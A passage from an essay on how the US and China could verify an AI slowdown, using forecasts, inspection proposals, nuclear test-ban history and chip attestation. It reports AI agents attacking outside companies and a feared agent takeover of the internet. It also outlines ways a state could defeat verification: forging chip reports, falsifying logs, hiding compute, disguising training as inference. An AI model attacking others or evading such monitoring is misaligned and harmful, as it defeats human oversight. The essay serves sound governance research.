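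- fitting the devices now is worth 0.5 × £7.5 billion − £3 billion = £0.75 billion
- waiting, and fitting them only if the news is good, is worth 0.5 × (£7.5 billion − £3 billion) = £2.25 billion

Waiting is better here unless the delay would destroy more than 40% of the benefit, for instance because a political opportunity might come and go in the meantime.

A £100 million research programme might train inspectors or test whether a seal on a server reveals tampering, which would be useful however developers train their models. Governments would want this work whatever they learned next year, so waiting would save them almost nothing and delay the work by a year. They also can't get some of the information they need just by waiting. For example, nobody can learn whether a seal withstands a skilled attacker until one has tried to break it. Economists who study investment under uncertainty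 recognise the need to learn by doing as a reason to start sooner, along with long construction times. They also treat a staged project as a chain of options, in which paying for one stage gives the investor the right, but not the obligation, to pay for the next.

Winter and Bullock divide the problem in a similar way. They want general capacity early but advise against early detailed rules, which are hard to undo and go out of date. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 system. A government that mass-produced monitoring devices for today's largest data centres would run the same risk of having them go out of date.

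Separating cheap research from costly deployment does not fully solve the problem. Every year that deployment is postponed, factories make more AI chips without any verification features, and these become harder to replace or retrofit as they accumulate. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to delay or when delay is expensive. Anthropic makes a related point about arms control, writing that regimes such as the one under the INF Treaty took decades to build and "We don't have that long." Someone who expects transformative AI within two or three years should accept more risk of wasted equipment than someone who expects it in fifteen. In either case, small trials in working data centres are probably worth paying for early, because they shorten the later stages without committing anyone to full deployment.

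### Would better hardware make a treaty likelier?

The break-even formula needs a figure for how much tools improve the chances of a deal. Anestrand (2026), in *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, comes closest to supplying one. Anestrand, who writes a forecasting newsletter, considers mechanisms in or around AI chips that could verify or enforce rules about their use. The article gives two estimates:

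- There is about a 15% chance that the United States and China will sign a treaty on AI development that involves such mechanisms by 2030.
- If tamper-evident versions, which show on inspection whether someone has interfered with them, are available by 2029, the chance of a US-China treaty by 2030 is about 30%.

The 30% covers any treaty between the two countries, so it should be compared with Anestrand's 18% estimate for any treaty rather than with the 15%, which covers only treaties that involve hardware mechanisms. The estimates therefore don't imply that good hardware would double the chance of a treaty. The 18% is close to the 19% on the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) was the starting point for the 15%. More than half of the 18% comes from non-binding agreements, which would probably be worth much less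 than a binding limit.

That leaves a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap still doesn't measure the effect of the hardware, because governments heading for a treaty have a reason to pay for the hardware first, and Anestrand expects them to. The article puts the chance of a significant governance initiative by 2030 at 60%, counting anything from domestic regulation to an international agreement. It gives tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware a 70% chance of reaching the market by 2030 with such an initiative, and 15% without one.

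These numbers show how much of the gap could appear even if hardware had no effect on treaties at all. The overall chance that the hardware arrives is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 48%. In 42 of those 48 percentage points there is also a governance initiative, so learning that the hardware exists raises the chance of an initiative from 60% to 87.5%. If treaties happen only where there is an initiative, an overall chance of 18% means a 30% chance in those cases. The chance of a treaty, given that the hardware exists, is then

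0.875 × 0.30 ≈ 26%

So about 8 of the 12 points could come from governments' interest in regulating AI, which would produce both the hardware and the treaty.

The speed of AI progress could also explain some of the gap. Anestrand gives a treaty by 2030 a 10% chance if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) arrives by then, and 30% if it does not. Slower progress would also give engineers more time to finish the hardware, so a treaty and working hardware would tend to appear together even if neither caused the other.

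All of these numbers are uncertain. Anestrand describes the estimates as largely intuitive and says the method "feels unreliable". The Metaculus forecast that both countries would be party to a treaty by 2030 had moved to 16% by August 2025, although the forecast for a similar question about signing one was 26%. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the two countries would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. All of these forecasts predate the July letter and the September agreement on a channel for AI incidents.

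Treating correlation as cause lowers the break-even value of a treaty considerably. The first calculation put the probability of getting both a window and a deal at 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05. If all 12 points were an effect of hardware, 0.12 would replace that 0.05, and a £300 million programme would break even if a treaty were worth about £8 billion. If only the remaining 4 points are a real effect, the treaty has to be worth £25 billion.

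## Whether missing tools or missing political will blocks a deal

Better tools will bring the United States and China closer to a deal only if the difficulty of checking compliance is part of what prevents one. If both governments wanted to limit AI but couldn't monitor each other, they could use the tools at once, but they would have no use for them if they preferred to race. If tools and will were both missing, a government that changed its mind might have no way to act.

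### The case that checking is the obstacle

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer suggested to Dario Amodei that Anthropic could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He wanted the United States to stop selling AI chips to China instead. He said this would leave the pace to companies like Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out.

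By September he wanted more than that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
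2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Without the third step, the slowdown has to be short. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's view that it should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China's. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into a US pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which is 6 to 18 months longer than that lead would last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making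 the risk very small would take many years. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that the lead might last longer during a slowdown, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less capable. It would probably still be shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed.

Verification researchers also worry that the tools designed to protect secrets cannot yet withstand a hostile government. A state controls the buildings where its chips run, so it could extract the key a chip uses to sign its reports and forge new ones, or fire a laser at the chip to change the data inside. Solving these problems might take years of research.

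Amodei's own objections go beyond missing tools, however. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Better verification would not change either belief. Yet according to a Chinese news report, 直新闻's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), he has also said that everyone should act if a pause could be global and verifiable and include China. His opposition therefore seems to depend at least partly on whether a pause can be verified.

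For now he would rather lengthen the American lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that he backs, including a Chip Security bill. Shultz objects that this approach inflames tensions with the country whose cooperation the United States most needs.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the wait for better tools is unnecessary. The two researchers, from the Center for AI Safety, think the United States and China could verify a slowdown with people. Their scheme, which they call Whole-Lab Inspection, would work like this:

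1. Each country sends inspectors into the other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors work alongside staff in offices and data centres, question them and examine the hardware.
2. The companies give the inspectors read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. An inspector can see about as much as a company's head of security but can't change anything.
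3. The inspectors concentrate on the jobs that use the most compute. AI agents help them search the records for possible violations.
4. To find hidden projects, the two governments make the leading chipmakers hand over their production and sales records. They compare the total with the compute at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data as a further check.

None of this requires new technology. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and routinely log experiments. Inspectors who read those records could also enforce more detailed rules than a FLOP limit. For example, they could restrict how long AI agents work on their own or stop agents from launching training runs. They could also test a model before and after post-training, the later stage in which developers build up particular skills, and block its release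 if it had improved too much.

In return, each government would have to let its rival's officials read the code, research plans and private conversations of its most valuable companies. Choussat and Khoja think this would change less than it seems to, because employees already move between companies and publish their research, and foreign intelligence services can bribe insiders or break into networks. In the earlier worked example, k should count only the harm that inspection adds. If a rival can steal most of the secrets anyway, k may be low even when inspectors see almost everything.

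That is a reasonable argument about algorithms, but inspectors would also learn where a data centre is vulnerable. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if either country refuses access, the other could slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers or launching cyberattacks on training runs. A government that expected such attacks would be reluctant to let its rival's inspectors in.

The scheme would probably work well against a company deceiving its own government, but a government that organised the cheating could falsify the logs or move the work to a secret site. Counting chips as they leave the factory would show how many exist, but not where they all are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced. No single country has all of them, but they would fill 100 clusters, and a cheat would need only one to finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 12 days.

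Choussat and Khoja expect their inspections to support many years of delay, during which the two countries could develop better methods. If they are right, an early programme to build new tools would barely raise the chance of a deal. But this assumes that both governments would let the inspectors in.

### An agreement that could work today

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues similarly judged that their draft treaty for MIRI would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it then, but that the political will did not exist.

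The draft's terms help explain why. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the compute that the draft allows for any training run. The draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that industry would bear costs and that inspections might expose sensitive information. A lot of money is at stake. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

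They still want the agreement ready before leaders ask for it. AI may start to improve itself quickly, and chips may spread to more places or come from more suppliers. Any of these changes would make violations harder to detect, so methods that are good enough today could fail by the time governments are willing to use them. This is a reason to prepare even if politics is the only obstacle now.

### If political will arrives suddenly

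Some people who work on verification expect governments to change their minds during a crisis rather than over years of treaty talks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force, whereas President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days to deal with the Cuban missile crisis.

Suppose a president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and asks the heads of the AI companies and the national security staff how far behind China is, whether it could be hiding large data centres, and what the companies would agree to. Nobody has good answers. Officials might then have two to four weeks to arrange an interim deal, which would give them about three months to work on a lasting one. They would use the methods they already trust, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records, and focus on the few data centres that could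 run the most dangerous training.

People who expect this kind of emergency recommend preparing for those first weeks with inspection procedures, better records of who owns AI chips, and satellite and thermal monitoring that agencies could use immediately. They also recommend writing the president's briefing in advance, including what the United States could offer China and what it would do if talks failed. Philanthropists could offer prizes to attract people from intelligence, arms control and hardware design, many of whom have never worked on AI.

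They would leave sophisticated chip mechanisms and cryptographic proofs until later. They argue that an alarmed government would not trust an unfamiliar device on its first day, and that far more money and talent would be available to develop one after an interim deal. This argument counts against building every kind of verification tool now. But money cannot speed up everything, and if new hardware took longer than three months, the interim deal would have to rely on inspections or expire.

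Tools could also help create political will. An official with a tested method can propose something specific, and a sceptic can no longer dismiss every proposal by saying nobody could check it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. It presents both as ways to create option value.

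Some objections to a deal would remain even with reliable verification. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. Reliable verification would answer that objection. But NIPP also thinks China wants a deal because it is behind, and an American who expects to win the race could refuse even a deal that made cheating impossible.

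Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. In this plan, an American sacrifice would influence Beijing first, and better tools would matter later, when the two sides had to agree on terms.

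### What leaders said in autumn 2026

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed with it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed the warning about competition but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially when the company suggesting it was winning. Much of the public also wanted slower progress. In an AP-NORC poll quoted in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

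President Trump's position was mixed. In December 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws. But in September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei applauded in his second essay. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed the same month, called for measures similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. Verification might reassure Trump about China, but it wouldn't make him favor regulation.

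In September China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). But when reporters asked about the American calls for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, and urged countries to promote "open and inclusive" development together (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*).

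In November the ministry again called for international cooperation on AI governance and said it was in contact with Washington about a possible summit (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*, 2026). On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, told a Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy, not to hold the technology back.

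On this evidence, political will looked scarcer than tools in late 2026. The Chinese speakers objected because they did not want to slow down, not because checking would be difficult. Smith (2026) had reached much the same view that September in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, writing that sceptics and China both needed to be "properly scared". Public statements are weak evidence, though, because a government that would accept a verifiable deal has little reason to say so before bargaining begins.

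The hotline is consistent with both explanations. It shows that the two governments can cooperate where they hardly need to check on each other, which fits the view that verification is the obstacle. It also requires neither of them to give up any AI development, so a lack of political will could explain the absence of a broader deal equally well.

### How to tell which obstacle matters more

A modest offer would be more informative. Suppose Washington proposed that each country inspect one of the other's large data centres, using only people and existing records. Beijing could respond in several ways:

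- It could accept, which would support Choussat and Khoja's claim that verification can start without new technology.
- It could refuse because the inspectors would see too much. Tools that reveal less might then make a deal possible.
- It could refuse to discuss any limit on AI, in which case better tools would be of little use until its attitude changed.

Beijing might not give its real reason for rejecting a verification proposal. Washington could test the stated reason by offering less intrusive versions. If Beijing raised a new objection to each one, access was probably never the problem. Beijing could test Washington's motives in the same way.

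The US government can monitor its own companies without China's permission, so technical obstacles to foreign inspections do not directly prevent it from limiting what those companies do. Many opponents say that such limits would let China take the lead. If they still opposed any limit once the US could reliably monitor China, their main objection must have been something else.

To find out whether tools create political will, researchers could record what officials say before and after a successful demonstration. They would have to allow for other events, since an alarming AI incident could increase both interest in a deal and funding for verification. The evidence would be most convincing if officials who had cited the difficulty of checking compliance changed their position after seeing a test, with no new incident in between.

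Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have already started work, could provide some evidence about how well inspections work. The company could secretly stage a harmless breach of its own rules and see whether the evaluators noticed. If they did, it would show that people with good access can catch a company that isn't trying very hard to hide a breach. Catching a hostile state would be much harder, and so would persuading it to let inspectors in.

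## What preparatory work did for nuclear arms control

Governments have built verification tools ahead of an agreement before. American scientists began large-scale work on monitoring underground nuclear tests in 1959, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. If early tools make agreements possible, there should be some evidence of it in those 37 years.

### Project Vela

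An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the two are hard to tell apart. In 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to design a monitoring network, with data from only one fully contained underground test. They recommended about 170 stations, which they thought could identify most explosions of 5 kilotons or more. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts how new American tests soon raised that threshold to about 20 kilotons. An Air Force seismologist then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a 5-kiloton explosion.

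In 1959 a panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner advised the White House to spend about $18 million a year on improving seismology, up from about $0.7 million. That September the Defense Department started Project Vela, funded through its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. No test ban existed when Vela began, but verification was already a major sticking point in the talks, according to Sandia Lab News, the newspaper of a US weapons laboratory.

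The money paid for some 125 standard stations, most of them outside the United States, and for a lot of basic science. Seismologists lowered their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to 40. They also learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing two kinds of wave. If an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. By the late 1960s, this method and better stations had reduced the number of ambiguous earthquakes from hundreds to roughly none, giving the United States the monitoring capability it had wanted in 1963.

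By then the governments had settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a full ban, which Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all apparently wanted. If so, the political opportunity for a full ban lasted from 1958 to 1963, and the tools to verify one arrived about five years late.

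This history is among the best arguments for building verification tools early, but another quarter of a century passed without a comprehensive ban after the tools were good enough. The 1963 treaty fits better with the idea that verification widens what rivals can agree on, because it banned only tests that each side expected to detect without entering the other's territory. Public alarm about fallout, however, also favored a treaty that left out underground tests, since a well-buried test releases very little.

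### Three inspections or seven

Seismologists could not identify every seismic event, so the United States wanted to inspect some suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In 1961 it asked for 20 visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. As Vela's results came in, the United States lowered its request to 8 to 10 by late 1962 and to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union rejected all inspections for part of 1962, saying they would help Western spies, and then went back to offering two or three. Better instruments helped cut the gap from 17 visits a year to four but did not close it.

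Daley points out that neither figure, three inspections or seven, came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Vela raised q, the chance of catching a cheat, but did much less to reduce k, the harm caused by access. American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic recording stations, which would have revealed less than inspectors. The Soviet Union wanted these instead of inspections, while the Western powers wanted both. Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a full ban even if the governments had agreed on a number.

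Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who has written a history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her account, technical evidence limits what anyone can reasonably say about monitoring. Instruments have detection limits, evasion costs money, and engineers can measure how often alarms are false. But politicians and officials decide whether monitoring is "adequate" when they decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and some of them have other reasons for wanting or not wanting the treaty.

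In the worked example, the floor on q depends on the two states' payoffs, but a domestic opponent can always demand a higher one. Better tools still help, because they remove some objections for good. After about 1970, nobody could honestly object to a test ban by citing hundreds of ambiguous Soviet earthquakes, though an opponent could still argue that the Soviets might hide a test in a way nobody had thought of yet.

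### A way to muffle a bomb

In 1959, Albert Latter of RAND proposed a way to hide underground nuclear tests, called cavity decoupling. If a bomb goes off in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock flexes and springs back instead of crushing, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Berkner's panel thought the apparent size of an explosion would probably fall only about tenfold, so that 50 kilotons would look like 5. Trials with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory but suggested a factor below 300.

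Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a ban, helped present the theory to the Soviet delegation and later wrote that they "seemed stunned". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to get round it. In Washington the theory was very useful to opponents of a ban. As Daley describes the argument, they could assume the geology and construction most convenient for cheating, then treat any remaining possibility of it as a reason to reject a ban. Supporters could reply that cheating would be hard to carry out and damaging if discovered.

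The engineering evidence favoured the supporters, but it came late. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons and expected it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not need to keep the work secret.

Governments had little choice but to do this research, since a Verifier who never studies cheating will miss it. The problem was that a theorist could describe a loophole years before anyone found out whether it was practical, and opponents could cite it in the meantime. Researchers who publish ways to evade AI monitoring could reduce this problem by estimating what each one would cost a state to carry out.

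### Twenty years of trial networks

In July 1973 seismologists from several countries gave papers at the disarmament conference in Geneva. Two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing and that the work needed a permanent group with a political mandate. The conference created the Group of Scientific Experts for this purpose on 22 July 1976. Experts from 27 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, took part in its first four sessions.

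Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, who was a member, describes three large trials:

- **1984.** Stations sent in short summaries of the signals they had recorded, mostly over the world weather service's telegraph lines.
- **1991.** They also sent full recordings over faster links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results.
- **1995 to 2000.** More than 50 countries helped run a prototype of a single international data centre in Arlington, which catalogued 99,212 events.

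The trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so the experts could practise every day without waiting for a nuclear test. Participating countries supplied stations, data and staff, and ARPA paid for much of the prototype centre.

Formal negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. The negotiators did not have to invent a seismic network because the experts had already tested a prototype. The treaty organisation in Vienna later took over the prototype's software, and many of the experts went to work there or represented their governments.

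The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has still not entered into force, but its monitoring system is running. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that the United States signed the treaty but has not ratified it. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the Trump administration said in 2018 that it would not seek ratification but would continue to support the monitoring system. A government can evidently support good verification tools even when it does not want the treaty.

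### American instruments in Kazakhstan

Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests in July 1985 and said verification would be no obstacle to a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took him at his word and on 28 May 1986 agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up monitoring stations around both countries' main test sites. Cochran, who negotiated the agreement, says in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987) that the group raised about $1 million from foundations and private donors in three weeks. The first station in Kazakhstan was running by 9 July.

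One purpose was to fix a calibration error. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude m, but the formula depends on the rock:

- US formula in 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ Y
- Nevada, as later measured: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, as later measured: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

In 1960 the American and Soviet governments were both willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Americans took this to mean 19 kilotons, but it corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the limit would have been four times stricter for the Soviet Union.

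The error later had the opposite effect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to more than 450 kilotons. US officials did not correct enough for the difference and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. Cochran writes that better analysis had eliminated the evidence for a violation. A verification regime that starts with untested instruments can produce false accusations as well as missed violations.

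The stations had a brief effect on American politics. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to withhold funding for a year from all but the smallest nuclear tests. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with persuading moderate members that Soviet attitudes had changed, but Congress dropped the measure within months. The Reagan administration, which opposed a comprehensive ban, would not let Soviet seismologists visit the American sites unless they first watched a demonstration of its preferred method. The Soviet side was not fully open either. Cochran, though an advocate, reports that when it resumed testing in February 1987, it had the stations switched off around each explosion, and that delays in restarting them kept them down about half the time.

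### The Joint Verification Experiment

The American method measured an explosion's size from the speed of the shock wave along a cable buried a few tens of metres from the bomb. The United States would not ratify the 1974 treaty until it had the right to use this method on Soviet tests above 75 kilotons. Soviet experts objected that the results could be wrong by a factor of two or more if the host country misled the visiting team about the rock or the layout.

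At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try out verification methods at each other's test sites. The Federation of American Scientists dates the explosion at the American site in this Joint Verification Experiment to 17 August 1988 and the one at the Soviet site to 14 September. Scientists from both countries attended both. Five days after the second explosion, the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a formal assessment of how well the United States could monitor Soviet compliance, and received the final version in July 1990. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and ratification followed on 11 December.

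The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that the experiment's success led to ratification. The timing is consistent with this, and no other favourable case has a shorter path from a test to a legal result. But the two governments had signed the treaty 14 years earlier, so the experiment cannot explain why they wanted the limit. Cochran suspected that the Reagan administration raised the verification issue mainly to distract Congress from a complete ban. If he was right, the experiment removed an obstacle that one of the parties had created. It was still worth doing, because it left the administration with no technical reason to resist ratification.

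### Britain inspects itself

Negotiators working on a chemical weapons treaty were considering "challenge inspections", which would let any member demand to inspect any site in another member's territory. From about 1988 to 1990, Britain's Ministry of Defence and Foreign Office practised these inspections at six British government facilities. A minister told Parliament that they wanted to find out whether Britain could prove its compliance and still protect its secrets (Hansard, 1990). Britain gave the results to the other negotiators in July 1990, and several countries ran their own trials.

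According to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), the main lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. The hosts needed to prepare carefully and limit what visitors saw. They also learned not to be too helpful, because inspectors became suspicious when they felt led around. This research into lowering k was cheap, and a government could do it without anyone else's permission.

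The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 included challenge inspections, but it is hard to say how much the trials contributed to that. The trials used teams of roughly ten people, too few for a large military or industrial site. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years in force, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations.

### Whether tools or thaws came first

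American spending does not fit very well with the idea that governments fund verification only when relations are improving, which would mean that the thaw explains both the tools and the treaties. ARPA's budget for seismic research fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, although the superpowers were negotiating a comprehensive test ban in the late 1970s. It was back up to $18 million by 1982, under a president who opposed such a ban. The military wanted to know what the Soviet Union was testing whether or not there was a treaty.

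Agreements also led to better monitoring tools. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made improved monitoring one of their conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, and Richards and Zavales find that the greatest improvements came after the treaty, from observing real underground tests.

Better relations between the superpowers mattered most for work that had to be done on the other side's territory. Vela's stations could go in friendly countries, and the Group of Scientific Experts kept meeting even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s. But American instruments reached Kazakhstan only after Gorbachev came to power, and the Joint Verification Experiment had to wait for a summit. The same is likely to be true of AI. American engineers can build and attack a monitoring device at home in any political climate, but they can't try it in a Chinese data centre until the Chinese government agrees.

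The test ban talks of 1994 to 1996 had both a political thaw and twenty years of preparation behind them, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022) reports that the convention took some twenty years of discussion. This suggests that a prepared network may have saved the test ban negotiators time. But for biological weapons, government experts studied verification measures in 1992 and 1993, during the same thaw, and the talks that followed still failed to produce a verification agreement. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. Preparation seems to have sped up a deal that governments already wanted, and I know of no case here in which it made governments want one.

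### How long the work took

| Work | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela's seismology | Launch, September 1959 | The capability wanted in 1963, late 1960s | Up to ten years |
| Group of Scientific Experts | Mandate, July 1976 | Treaty, September 1996 | Twenty years |
| First station in Kazakhstan | Agreement, May 1986 | Operation, July 1986 | Six weeks |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Summit, December 1987 | Second explosion, September 1988 | Nine months |
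| British practice inspections | About 1988 | Results, July 1990 | Two years |

The quick projects relied on equipment and knowledge that already existed. NRDC's scientists, for example, borrowed most of their first seismometers from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Their project had only three stations, far fewer than a national monitoring system would need. If AI follows this pattern, governments could install a few proven devices within weeks of a political decision, but only if the slow research was already done.

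The experts did less than twenty years of full-time work. Their first five sessions took up about seven working weeks in 20 months, although members did much more work at home between sessions. They also had to wait for communications to improve and for negotiations to begin. A full-time group with modern equipment could go much faster. Even at five times the speed, it would need four years, and Wolfe warned in July of an intelligence explosion within two years.

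### How AI differs

Amodo and others cite Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI. The comparison is weakest on physics, because a nuclear test sends waves through the whole planet and the country that sets it off can't stop them at the border. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says an American-funded seismic array in Norway recorded all the US and Soviet tests, as researchers confirmed once the Cold War was over. A training run produces far less evidence that outsiders can detect, so the Verifier needs much more help from the Prover, and more of the work depends on political relations improving.

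Seismologists could also keep using twenty-year-old findings, because earthquakes and explosions produced the same kinds of waves in 1996 as in 1976. AI developers, by contrast, change their chips and training methods every year or two.

Finally, the experts worked under an existing body, the disarmament conference in Geneva, which gave them a mandate, regular meetings and a way to report to governments on both sides of the Cold War. Daley calls them an imperfect model for AI partly for this reason. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents is not meant for testing equipment, so the two governments would have to create a body for joint technical work or find an existing one willing to take it on, which would add to the lead time.

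## Mechanisms in and around the chip

Outsiders can detect little of a training run, but the chips that carry it out could keep records of their work and sign them. An AI chip can already prove what it is and what basic software it runs, and with a little more engineering it could prove roughly where it is. It is much harder to prove to a government that does not trust the chip's owner what the chip has been computing, and a limit on training runs depends mostly on being able to do so.

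### What the chip is running

Every AI chip needs firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. With secure boot, the manufacturer signs each version of the firmware with a secret key, and the chip contains a public key that can check signatures but not create them. When the chip powers up, it runs only firmware whose signature passes the check, which keeps out versions the owner has altered. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the chip must also block downgrades to earlier versions. Scher and Thiergart write that H100s appear to have some protection against downgrades, but probably not enough, so a treaty might need new chips.

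Secure boot tells outsiders nothing. A Verifier in another country also needs remote attestation, a signed report from the chip about its own state:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. The Verifier sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip computes a hash of its firmware and settings, a short string that would change if anyone altered them.
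4. The chip signs the hash together with the random number and sends both back.
5. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against a list of approved versions. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording.

Confidential computing adds privacy by running a program in a protected area of the chip, known as a trusted execution environment, and encrypting whatever leaves it, so even the owner of the data centre can't read the data. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, mainly for customers who don't want a cloud company to see their work. Two governments could use it to check each other by agreeing on a program that reads a developer's training records and reports only whether they comply. Attestation would show that this program, and no other, had read the records.

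Both governments would have to trust the manufacturer not to certify a fake chip, and trust the key's physical protection to stop a Prover from extracting it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether trusted execution environments can robustly attest to a chip's identity or to the data it is processing.

Ordinary attestation also doesn't show whether a chip is being used for training or inference, which matters most for a treaty, because the same firmware can run both. An extra component could take a fingerprint of the model weights each time they are loaded onto the chip. Inference reuses the same weights while training keeps changing them, so a few thousand different fingerprints would suggest inference and a huge number would suggest training. A developer might find ways to disguise one as the other, but the Verifier would at least have some evidence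 about use without seeing the weights.

### Where the chip is

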